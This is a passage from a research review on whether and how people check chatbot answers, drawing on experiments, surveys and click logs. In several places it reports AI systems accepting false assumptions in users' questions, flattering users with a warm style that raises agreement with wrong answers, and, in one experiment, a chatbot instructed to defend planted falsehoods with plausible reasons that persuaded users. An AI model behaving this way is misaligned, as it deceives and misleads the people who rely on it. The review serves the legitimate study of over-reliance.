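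A user's question can also influence a chatbot's answer. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites earlier research in which questions containing a false assumption made AI systems more likely to accept misinformation. Its tests therefore present each claim to the chatbots twice, once as a fact-checker would and once as a person who believes the claim would. If a chatbot would go along with a user's assumption whether or not it was true, its agreement is not evidence of reliability. A user who treats that agreement as evidence will trust the chatbot more each time it repeats one of their mistakes.

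Plausibility affects what people check as well as whom they trust, since a surprising answer is an obvious one to check. Suppose ten of 100 answers are wrong, and four of the wrong answers and six of the right ones seem odd to the user. Checking the ten odd answers will find four errors, while checking ten at random would find one on average. The other six errors look fine, so a user who checks only what seems odd will never find them, however much time they have. This may partly explain why more of the students with the rigged calculator became suspicious of the false subtraction than of the false division, whose answer looked about right.

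General distrust of a source may not protect people from a plausible falsehood. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A warning beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In the second experiment, correcting the article's content reduced its influence, and combining the correction with the warning eliminated it. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, lower trust in a source automatically weakens the effect of its claims. These readers don't seem to have discounted the article in this way, at least not enough for the experiments to detect.

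### Longer explanations

Readers who know too little to judge whether an answer is plausible can still see how much explanation comes with it. In the second part of a study on how people perceive a language model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues used explanations of three lengths. They gave 179 people 40 questions each, along with a model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The shortest version gave no reasons. For a physics question about two colliding carts, a typical example was "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The other two versions, short and long, gave reasons and had median lengths of 34 and 115 words for GPT-3.5.

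People rated answers with short explanations as more likely to be right than answers with none, and answers with long explanations as more likely still. But the explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings separated the two with a score of 0.54 for answers with long explanations and 0.57 for answers with none, where 0.5 is chance.

The long versions contained more argument and more words, so the experiment can't show which of the two people found convincing. An expert might have spotted a flaw in the extra reasoning, but most of the participants were not experts. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so overruling it made them slightly less accurate. The models in the study are obsolete, but the result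 depends more on the readers than on the models. It would change if longer explanations from newer models were a better sign of accuracy, or if laypeople could spot the newer models' mistakes more easily.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. Seeing the model's explanations made them much more confident but only slightly more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study was small, and it measured how well people understood the model, not whether they could tell when it was wrong.

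### Finished-looking work

A chatbot can also produce a formatted report or a working program, which may look more finished than a conversational reply. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) looked at how people respond to such output from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It used an automated classifier to look for 11 kinds of behaviour, such as checking facts or giving examples, in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an "artifact", Anthropic's term for a document, code, an interactive tool or similar output.

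In these conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

These drops are proportionally large because few users do any of these things. Figures in Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* imply that users questioned Claude's reasoning in about 16% of all the conversations and pointed out missing context in about 20%, so the drops are roughly a fifth and a quarter of those rates. Users were more likely to ask for revisions when Claude made an artifact, and in the sample as a whole, people who asked for revisions questioned Claude more, so the drops did not occur because users took the first version and left.

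The guide calls this pattern "the artifact effect", though both publications say the data show only a correlation. Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may assume polished work is finished and see no need to question it. They may be using artifacts for tasks where factual precision matters less than appearance or function, such as designing an interface. Or they may be checking the work in ways the conversation doesn't record, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

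The third explanation is quite likely for code, since running a program is the natural way to test it and often works better than asking Claude about its reasoning. It is less convincing for documents, which can't fail as obviously. Separate figures for code and documents would help decide between the explanations. If fact-checking fell just as much for documents that make factual claims, polish would be a more likely cause. The sample also probably contains many early adopters, who may check more or less than other people.

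### Conversational style

Experiments can separate style from content better than records of real conversations can. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether a chatbot that gives false information is more persuasive when it is more conversational. They told 477 participants that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, published by Penn State University.

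Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style makes people less likely to apply their usual assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or recognise emotions. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that warmth had a related effect, making people agree more with a chatbot's incorrect answers.

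Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants could check the information. One group had no way to check it, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third group had to click a verification button before going on. A fourth could choose whether to click one, and nearly half did. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Those who clicked by choice may have been more doubtful to begin with, but that wouldn't explain the fall in trust among those who had to click.

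All the health information in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. Outside the laboratory, a plainer style might make people doubt true answers as much as false ones, which would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a mixture of true and false answers to find out whether style affects how well people tell them apart.

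### Citations

Citations differ from the other features of presentation because readers can follow them to evidence outside the answer. Some readers check the answer by opening the cited page and looking for the claim, while others notice only that there is a link and rely on the answer's appearance. Both behaviors were common in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues.

Seeing evidence can make people too confident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of retrieved passages, AI-written explanations, both or neither. Those who saw passages were more confident than those who saw only explanations, whether their judgements were right or wrong. On wrong judgements, average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People without any help had low confidence throughout. The AI systems of 2023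 were much weaker than today's, but the passages were not AI-written, so the finding about them is less likely to be out of date.

A citation can mislead if the cited page is unreliable or doesn't support the answer. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* examines these two problems separately. Readers can often get some idea of a page's reliability from the website's name, but they have to open the page to learn whether it supports the answer. A link to a respected medical journal could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who doesn't click it. The presence of links also doesn't help readers choose what to check if right and wrong answers both include them, as in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues.

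## Which AI answers people check, and whether they catch the errors

Yazan and colleagues recorded what 199 people did when they could check a chatbot's answers by opening the pages it cited, searching the web or asking another AI. Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on whether the answer was wrong.

### Checking as a personal habit

Participants answered six obscure multiple-choice questions. One asked which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil, and another asked which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The page for each question showed an answer, with links, from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, in a random arrangement. They could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension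 logged the pages they opened.

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary website for all six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 opened one for some questions but not others. Overall, participants opened a website for about 55% of the questions. If everyone had had the same 55% chance of opening one for each question, only about seven people would have done so for all six questions or for none.

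People were no more likely to open a website or consult another AI when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right. This was partly because they knew little about the topics, rating their familiarity at about 2 out of 7, and partly because the researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to have a similar structure. For example, someone who knows nothing about South American plants has no reason to doubt the chatbot when it answers "Venezuela" instead of "Colombia", the correct answer.

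People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check their answers. In the researchers' statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in trust divided the odds that a person would open a website by about 15, but the differences between people that the model could not explain were about twice as large as this effect. Thinking that a question was hard for a chatbot had a smaller effect, raising the odds by about half for each standard deviation.

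Checking may have partly caused these ratings, because participants rated each question's difficulty after answering it and their trust in chatbots at the end. Someone who looked up three answers and found them wrong would have good reason to report low trust.

At the end, participants explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. The researchers classed 33 of them as always checking and 115 as checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. The other 51 did not mention checking. Only 54 people opened websites for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 conditional checkers must have opened them for every question or for none. People who describe a rule for choosing what to check may therefore treat every answer alike in practice. Their accounts could still be accurate, because a person who checks whenever the subject is unfamiliar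 would have checked all six of these answers, and some may have varied their use of other AI tools instead.

Participants probably checked more than they would have at home. They knew the extension was recording them, they had a search button on every page, and they earned ten pence for each correct answer. Most people who started the study left after learning about the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

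### Whether checking caught the errors

Participants who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which sources conflict, and had used the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, a participant who looked up the deadliest man-eater could easily find pages about mosquitoes, the chatbot's wrong answer, when the right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, and the researchers suspect that a single page agreeing with the chatbot was often enough to satisfy them. They cannot confirm this from the log, which shows which pages people opened but not what they read there.

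People who consulted other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or the AI summary in a search engine, tended to be more accurate overall, but this is weak evidence that a second AI catches errors. The link was clear only when the first chatbot was right, so the second AI may mostly have reassured people about correct answers. People were also no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than they usually did, so those who used them more may just have been better at finding information. A second AI may also share the first one's errors.

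Participants who said they understood chatbot terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although they did not check significantly more than others. They may have been better at judging what they found.

In the same experiment, a randomly chosen group of participants saw the neutral answers rewritten in a warm style, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and a friendly offer to continue. The warm style had no measurable effect on checking, but when the answer was wrong, it roughly doubled the odds that people would choose that answer.

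Yazan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's warmth sways people who are torn between conflicting sources. They stress that warmth increased agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers, but the increase for right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which would do more good than harm if the chatbot were usually right. Warmth also didn't significantly reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because many who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

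### How people work when they accept errors

A log of visited pages shows little about what people do with an answer. Liu and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 participants as they worked with a chatbot that gave them planted falsehoods. Participants had 15 minutes for each task. In a quiz, they ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. They also summarised a 700-word scientific article, about which the chatbot could give 11 false details, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, about which it could give 20.

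Some of these errors were easy to check. For example, the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, and the chatbot changed this to cells. Participants had the original text on the same screen.

The researchers used software to group similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity. They then looked for groups linked to unusually high or low reliance on the chatbot's errors, and found five patterns. For the article and the trip, they measured reliance by counting the errors left in the finished work. For the quiz, they measured how much worse people's rankings were with the chatbot than without it.

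| Task | People who relied more on the errors | People who relied less on the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three passages a minute and sometimes revised them |
| Article and trip | No matching pattern | Scrolled through the task page at the start, apparently reading it |
| Quiz | Went back to the chatbot's answer for each item they ranked | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked several items without going back |
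| Article | Scrolled quickly to a large block of text and copied or pasted it whole | Placed the cursor at particular spots and made small changes |
| Quiz | Paused for a long time, then typed questions to the chatbot, but still accepted its answers | No matching pattern |

The last pattern came from only nine people, but it shows that people can notice a problem and still miss the error. When the chatbot recommended taking matches to the moon, one person in this group raised a good objection: "But there is no air on the moon?" But the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its ranking with plausible reasons, so asking it to explain produced more false arguments. One participant who had disagreed with the chatbot and discussed the reasons with it reported that "it convinced me".

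Follow-up questions worked better in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where the chatbot could search the web again and change its answer. Participants were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent it more messages than they usually did. Asking a chatbot to reconsider can help if it corrects its mistakes when challenged, but users usually can't tell whether it will. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to ask the chatbot and less likely to look elsewhere.

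Some of the five patterns follow almost automatically from how Liu and colleagues measured reliance. If someone pastes a paragraph without editing it, any error in it ends up in the finished work, though the same habit would do little harm if the text were accurate. The software produced 154 groups of activity, but only 18 both passed the researchers' tests and stood out for high or low reliance. Some of those 18 contained fewer than ten people. Participants may also have rushed because they had a time limit and were told to use the chatbot. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict who will accept errors.

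### What people say and what logs record

Surveys suggest that checking is fairly common. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and the United States. F-Secure sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in worries about AI. Of the chatbot users surveyed, 29.9% said they regularly check answers, 34.6% sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. Almost nine in ten said checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility.

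Respondents' reasons for not checking suggest that many rely on whether an answer sounds plausible. Nearly half (47.3%) agreed with the statement "If the response sounds right, I don't question it further", more than twice as many as chose any other reason. Asked separately what stops them from checking, 37.5% said they had no reliable source to check against, while only 19.2% said checking took too long.

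People who used chatbots for many kinds of task were also more likely to check the answers rarely or never than people who used them only for certain tasks (41.4% against 25.8%). F-Secure points out that cause and effect could run in either direction. Using a chatbot for everything may lead people to form one general opinion of it, or people who seldom check may feel freer to use it for everything.

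Browsing records give a much lower figure than surveys for how often people follow the links in AI answers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, found that 33% of people who had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week said they always or often clicked through to the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used a month of browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to share them. They clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had a summary.

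These figures are hard to reconcile. If a third of people clicked at least half the time, and searched about as much as everyone else, at least one visit in six would lead to a click. The survey and the log cover different countries, and Pew's method misses some clicks because it looked only at the first three cited links and the next page each person opened. These differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Reuters Institute warned that people's answers might not match their behaviour, but it also cited Pew when calling its results "broadly in line with web-tracking data", which seems to greatly overstate the agreement.

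The gap between what people say and what they do may be similar for chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports on a survey that included a question in 27 countries about clicking through to original sources. According to Press Gazette, 42% of people who get news from chatbots said they always or often do this. None of these studies tests that claim against click logs. People also click for reasons other than checking. Of the chatbot users who said they click through, 51% did so because they wanted more detail, though they were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say that they wanted to verify the news.

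Two studies appear to conflict on whether people who trust AI check its answers less. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots checked less. In the six-country survey, people who trusted AI search answers said they clicked through more often than people who distrusted them (46% against 20%). The Reuters Institute suggests that trusting readers click to learn more, or that people come to trust the answers after seeing that the sources support them. A difference in what the studies measured may also help to explain the conflict. The survey asked about clicking through from AI answers, while in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the ordinary websites that people opened. Someone who distrusts an AI answer may ignore both the answer and its links and run their own search.

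For the same reason, people may check more AI summaries than the 1% click rate suggests. They can compare a summary with the other search results on the page, open one of those results or search again. But in Pew's data, people opened one of the other results on only 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

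In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found that these differences remained after they allowed for the form of the query and each person's habits. A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen shows that the summaries themselves reduce clicking. In early 2026 they recruited over 1,000 people and removed the summaries from Google for a randomly chosen group. They report in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that when summaries appeared, they cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. Many of the lost clicks were probably not checks, since people used to open a page to get the answer. Still, anyone who opened two or three pages had a chance to notice if they disagreed.

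Readers ignored citations long before AI summaries existed. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged readers' behaviour on the English Wikipedia and found that they clicked on a reference in only 0.29% of page views. In a month, 93% of the cited links received no clicks. Readers clicked on references more often in short articles and in low-quality ones. Piccardi and colleagues think these readers were more likely looking for information the article lacked than checking it because it looked poor. On computers, readers held the cursor over footnotes much more often than they clicked on references, but this displays only the reference, not the cited page.

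Rare checks do more good on Wikipedia than with a chatbot. According to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), links in Wikipedia's references received more than 14 million clicks in one month, and any reader who finds an error can correct it for later readers. A chatbot usually writes its answer for one person, so nobody else will check it if that person doesn't.

### What tasks with half the answers wrong can show

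Researchers fill their experiments with wrong answers so that they have enough errors to analyse. Yazan and colleagues had 1,194 answers, 597 of them wrong. If the chatbot had been wrong only 5% of the time, they would have had about 60 wrong answers, and would have needed nearly 12,000 answers to get 597 wrong ones.

Commercial systems are right much more often than that chatbot was. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% of questions about the news correctly and GPT-5 answered 85.0%, though newer models have since replaced both. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) divided Google's AI summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. These percentages are not error rates, because a claim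 can match its source and still be false. Still, a reader who opens a cited page will usually find that it supports the summary, which makes it easier to understand why so few people check.

How much checking is sensible depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If the checks work, a person who checks every answer will find, on average, one error in every two answers from a chatbot that is wrong half the time, and one in every 20 from a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time. Yazan and colleagues describe some of the people who searched for every question and preferred the search results as under-relying on the chatbot. That label fits people who rejected right answers, but checking every answer is reasonable when the source is wrong half the time.

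General scepticism also does more harm as a source improves. When participants rated a question one standard deviation harder for the chatbot, their odds of answering correctly were about 2.5 times as high if the chatbot was wrong, but almost five times lower if it was right. The result was a small net loss in the experiment, which had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, such doubt would do harm on 19 answers for each one on which it helped.

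Other results depend less on the error rate. If people check right and wrong answers equally often, as they did in this experiment, they check the same share of errors as of all answers, whatever the error rate. So if readers of Google's summaries are no more likely to click on a source when the summary is wrong, about 99 in 100 readers of a wrong summary will not click on one.

This assumes that people don't change their habits as errors become rarer. Yazan and colleagues' participants did not know that the researchers had planted wrong answers. Half the answers were wrong, but participants opened websites about as often for later questions as for earlier ones. Since they did not become noticeably more wary over six questions, a lower error rate might not have changed their behaviour much either. Months of mostly right answers could have a larger effect.

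The kind of error matters as well as the number. Yazan and colleagues planned to take all their questions from a set that chatbots had previously answered badly, but found that current models got most of them right. They kept one and wrote five new ones, using conflicting sources and easily missed details. Such questions are unusual in everyday life, but they may resemble the ones that good models still get wrong. If so, the remaining errors will mostly be on topics where the web itself is confusing, and a quick search will often fail to reveal them. Many of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted were simpler, such as a wrong admission price, and people could have caught them by looking at the right page.

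## How stakes, effort and incentives change checking

Checking catches errors but wastes effort when the answer is right, so how much checking makes sense depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort a check takes. People do respond to both, but the small payments researchers offer have not been enough to get them to challenge most wrong answers.

### When a check is worth its cost

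A check is worth its cost if

p × d × L > c.

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss that finding it would avoid, and c is the cost of checking, including the user's time.

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of a certain kind of question wrong. Looking up an answer takes ten minutes, which the user values at $2.50, and exposes 80% of errors. If a wrong answer would cost $500, the check saves an average of $20 (0.05 × 0.8 × $500), far more than the $2.50 of time it takes. If a wrong answer would cost $20, the check saves an average of only 80 cents, so the user should accept the answer unchecked. Checking is worthwhile when a wrong answer would cost more than $62.50.

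When a source never signals doubt, p varies little from answer to answer, at least among questions of the same kind, and the user has to estimate it from evidence such as the source's track record. The user must then choose which answers to check based on the stakes and the cost of checking. In the example, the user should check every answer on which more than $62.50 depends and accept the rest. Auditors have a related concept, materiality, the size above which an error could change a reader's decision.

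A warning signal would change which answers the user should check. Suppose the chatbot flagged one answer in ten, and that 32% of the flagged answers and 2% of the others were wrong, so the overall error rate was still 5%. A flagged answer would be worth checking if more than about $10 depended on it, but an unflagged one would be worth checking only above about $156. Without the flags, the user accepts some answers with $20 at stake that are quite likely to be wrong, and spends time checking some with $100 at stake that are very probably right.

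The cost of a check can vary as much as the stakes. At the same hourly rate, spending ten seconds to open a link and find the right line costs about four cents. If this check were as good as the longer one, it would be worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than about a dollar.

Even a quick check wastes time if it would miss the error. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who opened more websites were no more accurate, so d, the chance that a check catches an error, may have been close to zero for those questions. A check can also lead the user to reject a right answer, a risk left out of the simple rule. If that happened with 2% of right answers, and each rejection cost as much as accepting a wrong answer, the ten-minute check would break even at a loss of about $119 instead of $62.50.

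*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) generalizes the rule for workers who hand tasks to an AI. In its model, finding an error helps only if the worker can then do the task correctly, and redoing it takes time. If the worker has a 75% chance of getting it right and would spend $50 worth of time, finding a $500 error saves $325 on average. Workers in the model also choose how hard to check. They catch the obvious errors in the first few minutes and fewer after that, so a quick look can be worthwhile even when a thorough check is not.

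Timing also matters when an AI agent does a task in many steps. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, a user who waits until the end will find a mistake about 40% of the time, and the agent may have built several later steps on it. Checking after every step avoids this but takes up the user's time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an algorithm that works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks that takes the least time in total. It assumes that a user who sees something wrong looks back for the first faulty step and corrects it, and that the agent then redoes everything after it.

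### Making errors easier to see

If people weigh effort against benefits even roughly in this way, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking gets easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a series of experiments with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so these participants could check the suggestion by following the path instead of solving the maze.

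Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10, where they could easily find the exit themselves. The path made no clear difference at either size, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes. It did reduce over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where it saved the most work because following a path is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

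The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no path. For another 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small and the colour made the error hard to miss, but the result shows that people did not follow the AI once they could see it was wrong.

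A chatbot's explanations rarely expose its errors like this. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the chatbot gave plausible reasons for its planted falsehoods, and checking those reasons could take more work than checking the original claim. A link that opens at the exact sentence meant to support a claim would be more like the highlighted path, because readers could see at once whether the sentence was there.

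### Paying people to be right

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward. They had 114 people each solve some of the largest mazes for one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents.

By this rule, participants were probably sensible to take less care over the one-cent mazes. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a check always works, checking a 50-cent maze gains ten cents on average. At the usual pay in these experiments, $4 for 20 minutes, ten cents is the pay for half a minute, so the check is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. For a one-cent maze, the limit is about half a second.

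*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time.

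In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they did not consult it.

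The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Participants without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people are tempted to give anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people who had it still solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it.

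The second experiment made checking harder for some participants by giving them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered their accuracy, but when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered one group 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Rejection of the chatbot's wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and acceptance of its right answers rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. People had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious.

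The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show how much each contributed. Payment makes errors more costly, while feedback gives people evidence of how often the chatbot is wrong. Some of the improvement may also have come from participants working harder on the puzzles, since payment and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one puzzle that each participant had to solve without the chatbot. Participants who received both still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

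### Paying people to admit they don't know

Someone who cannot check an answer can decline to use it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose these details because web text rarely mentions them and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know", and the researchers counted blank and nonsense responses as that answer.

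In one experiment, people without AI answered 44% of the questions with "I don't know" or the equivalent. Among people who could ask for the AI's answer, the figure was 3%.

Three further experiments added payment for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the second, the researchers reminded people of the payment before every question. In the third, they also showed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

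| Share of "I don't know" responses | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment explained once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Reminder before each question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Reminder, and AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Marcoccia and colleagues found that payment had a small effect on "I don't know" responses with or without AI, and that access to AI had a much larger one. They had predicted that payment would increase these responses less when AI was available, but found no sign of this.

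Where people had to request the AI's answers, payments reduced their requests from about 5.3–5.4 of the six questions to 4.5–4.9. The share of questions they answered correctly rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. Some people evidently rejected the AI's answer and gave their own. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked the answers up, so it is unclear whether the improvement reflects more checking.

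Most participants with AI would have earned more by saying "I don't know" every time. Based on the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers, people with AI and payment lost about six cents per question on average in all three experiments, while people without AI lost about one cent or less.

### When accepting an unchecked answer makes sense

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was nearly always wrong, people's reliance on it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know this, and nobody told them during the task which of their answers were right. With these payments, answering pays more on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who had AI and were paid reported average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. Someone who believed an answer had a 73.5%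 chance of being right would expect to gain almost five cents by giving it.

The participants who believed the AI were mistaken, but trusting it may have been reasonable given what they knew about chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and all of them failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Trusting the AI is harder to defend for participants who remembered the film and gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Some must have done this, because people with AI gave fewer correct answers than people without it. But even these participants may have had good reason to trust a chatbot over a vague memory.

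The psychologist Neville Moray raised a similar objection to the use of "complacency" to describe operators who missed a fault in an automated system. He argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often the operator should have looked. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, calling an observer complacent requires showing that they sample something "less often than is optimal", given what is going on in the system. A missed fault doesn't prove this, because even an operator who checks at optimal intervals will miss faults that come and go between checks.

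The earlier $20 example shows the same thing. Over 100 such answers, a user who checks nothing loses $100 to five errors, but checking them all would cost $250 and prevent only $80 of that loss.

Moray and Inagaki also objected that the word "complacency" blames the operator. In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". If a check takes ten minutes because the source shows no evidence for its answers, a designer could do more to shorten it than a user.

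Moray's standard is hard to apply because, as SKYbrary notes, the best rate of looking is very difficult to define. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to define it for a flight simulator in which people had several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigned each pattern of attention a penalty, and the pattern with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. By this measure, people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, which one would not expect if growing complacency were the cause.

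Checking takes attention away from other tasks. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A pilot who watches the automation less to focus on flying the aircraft may be making a sensible choice.

By Moray's standard, most of these experiments can't show that people checked too little. To show that, researchers would need to know how likely people thought an error was, what they expected a check to achieve and how much they minded the effort. The strongest evidence that people checked too little comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where people had money at stake, kept learning that some of their answers were wrong, and could have tested many of the chatbot's answers with simple arithmetic. But they had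 only seven puzzles to learn from, and the 20 cents at stake was a small amount.

Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance describes, suggested replacing "complacency" with two explanations. Either the person did not see the risk, or they saw it and accepted it. Better information about the error rate would help someone who underestimates the risk, but it would do little for someone who knows the risk and thinks checking isn't worth the trouble. That person would need an easier check or would have to bear more of the loss from an error.

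Often the person who decides whether to check bears only a small part of the loss. In the Horizon case, the Post Office decided to treat the data as reliable, and the postmasters suffered for it. Suppose an error costs an employer $500 but costs the responsible employee only $70 in lost time and reputation. The chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and a $2.50 check catches four in five of its errors. Each check saves the employee $2.80 on average, which is more than it costs, so the employee checks, and 1% of answers end up wrong.

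Now suppose a better chatbot is wrong only 4% of the time. The check saves the employee $2.24, less than it costs, so the employee stops checking and 4% of answers end up wrong. The improvement in the chatbot therefore raises the employer's average loss from $5 to $20 per answer.

In a model by Huang and colleagues, access to AI can make some workers less valuable to their employer because they hand over their work and check too little. This happens even though the workers know how good the AI is and choose whatever suits them best. Two workers who differ only slightly in how well they spot errors may choose differently, with one doing the task by hand and the other leaving it to the AI. The model shows what can happen with rational workers, but not how often it does.

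### Making people stop and think

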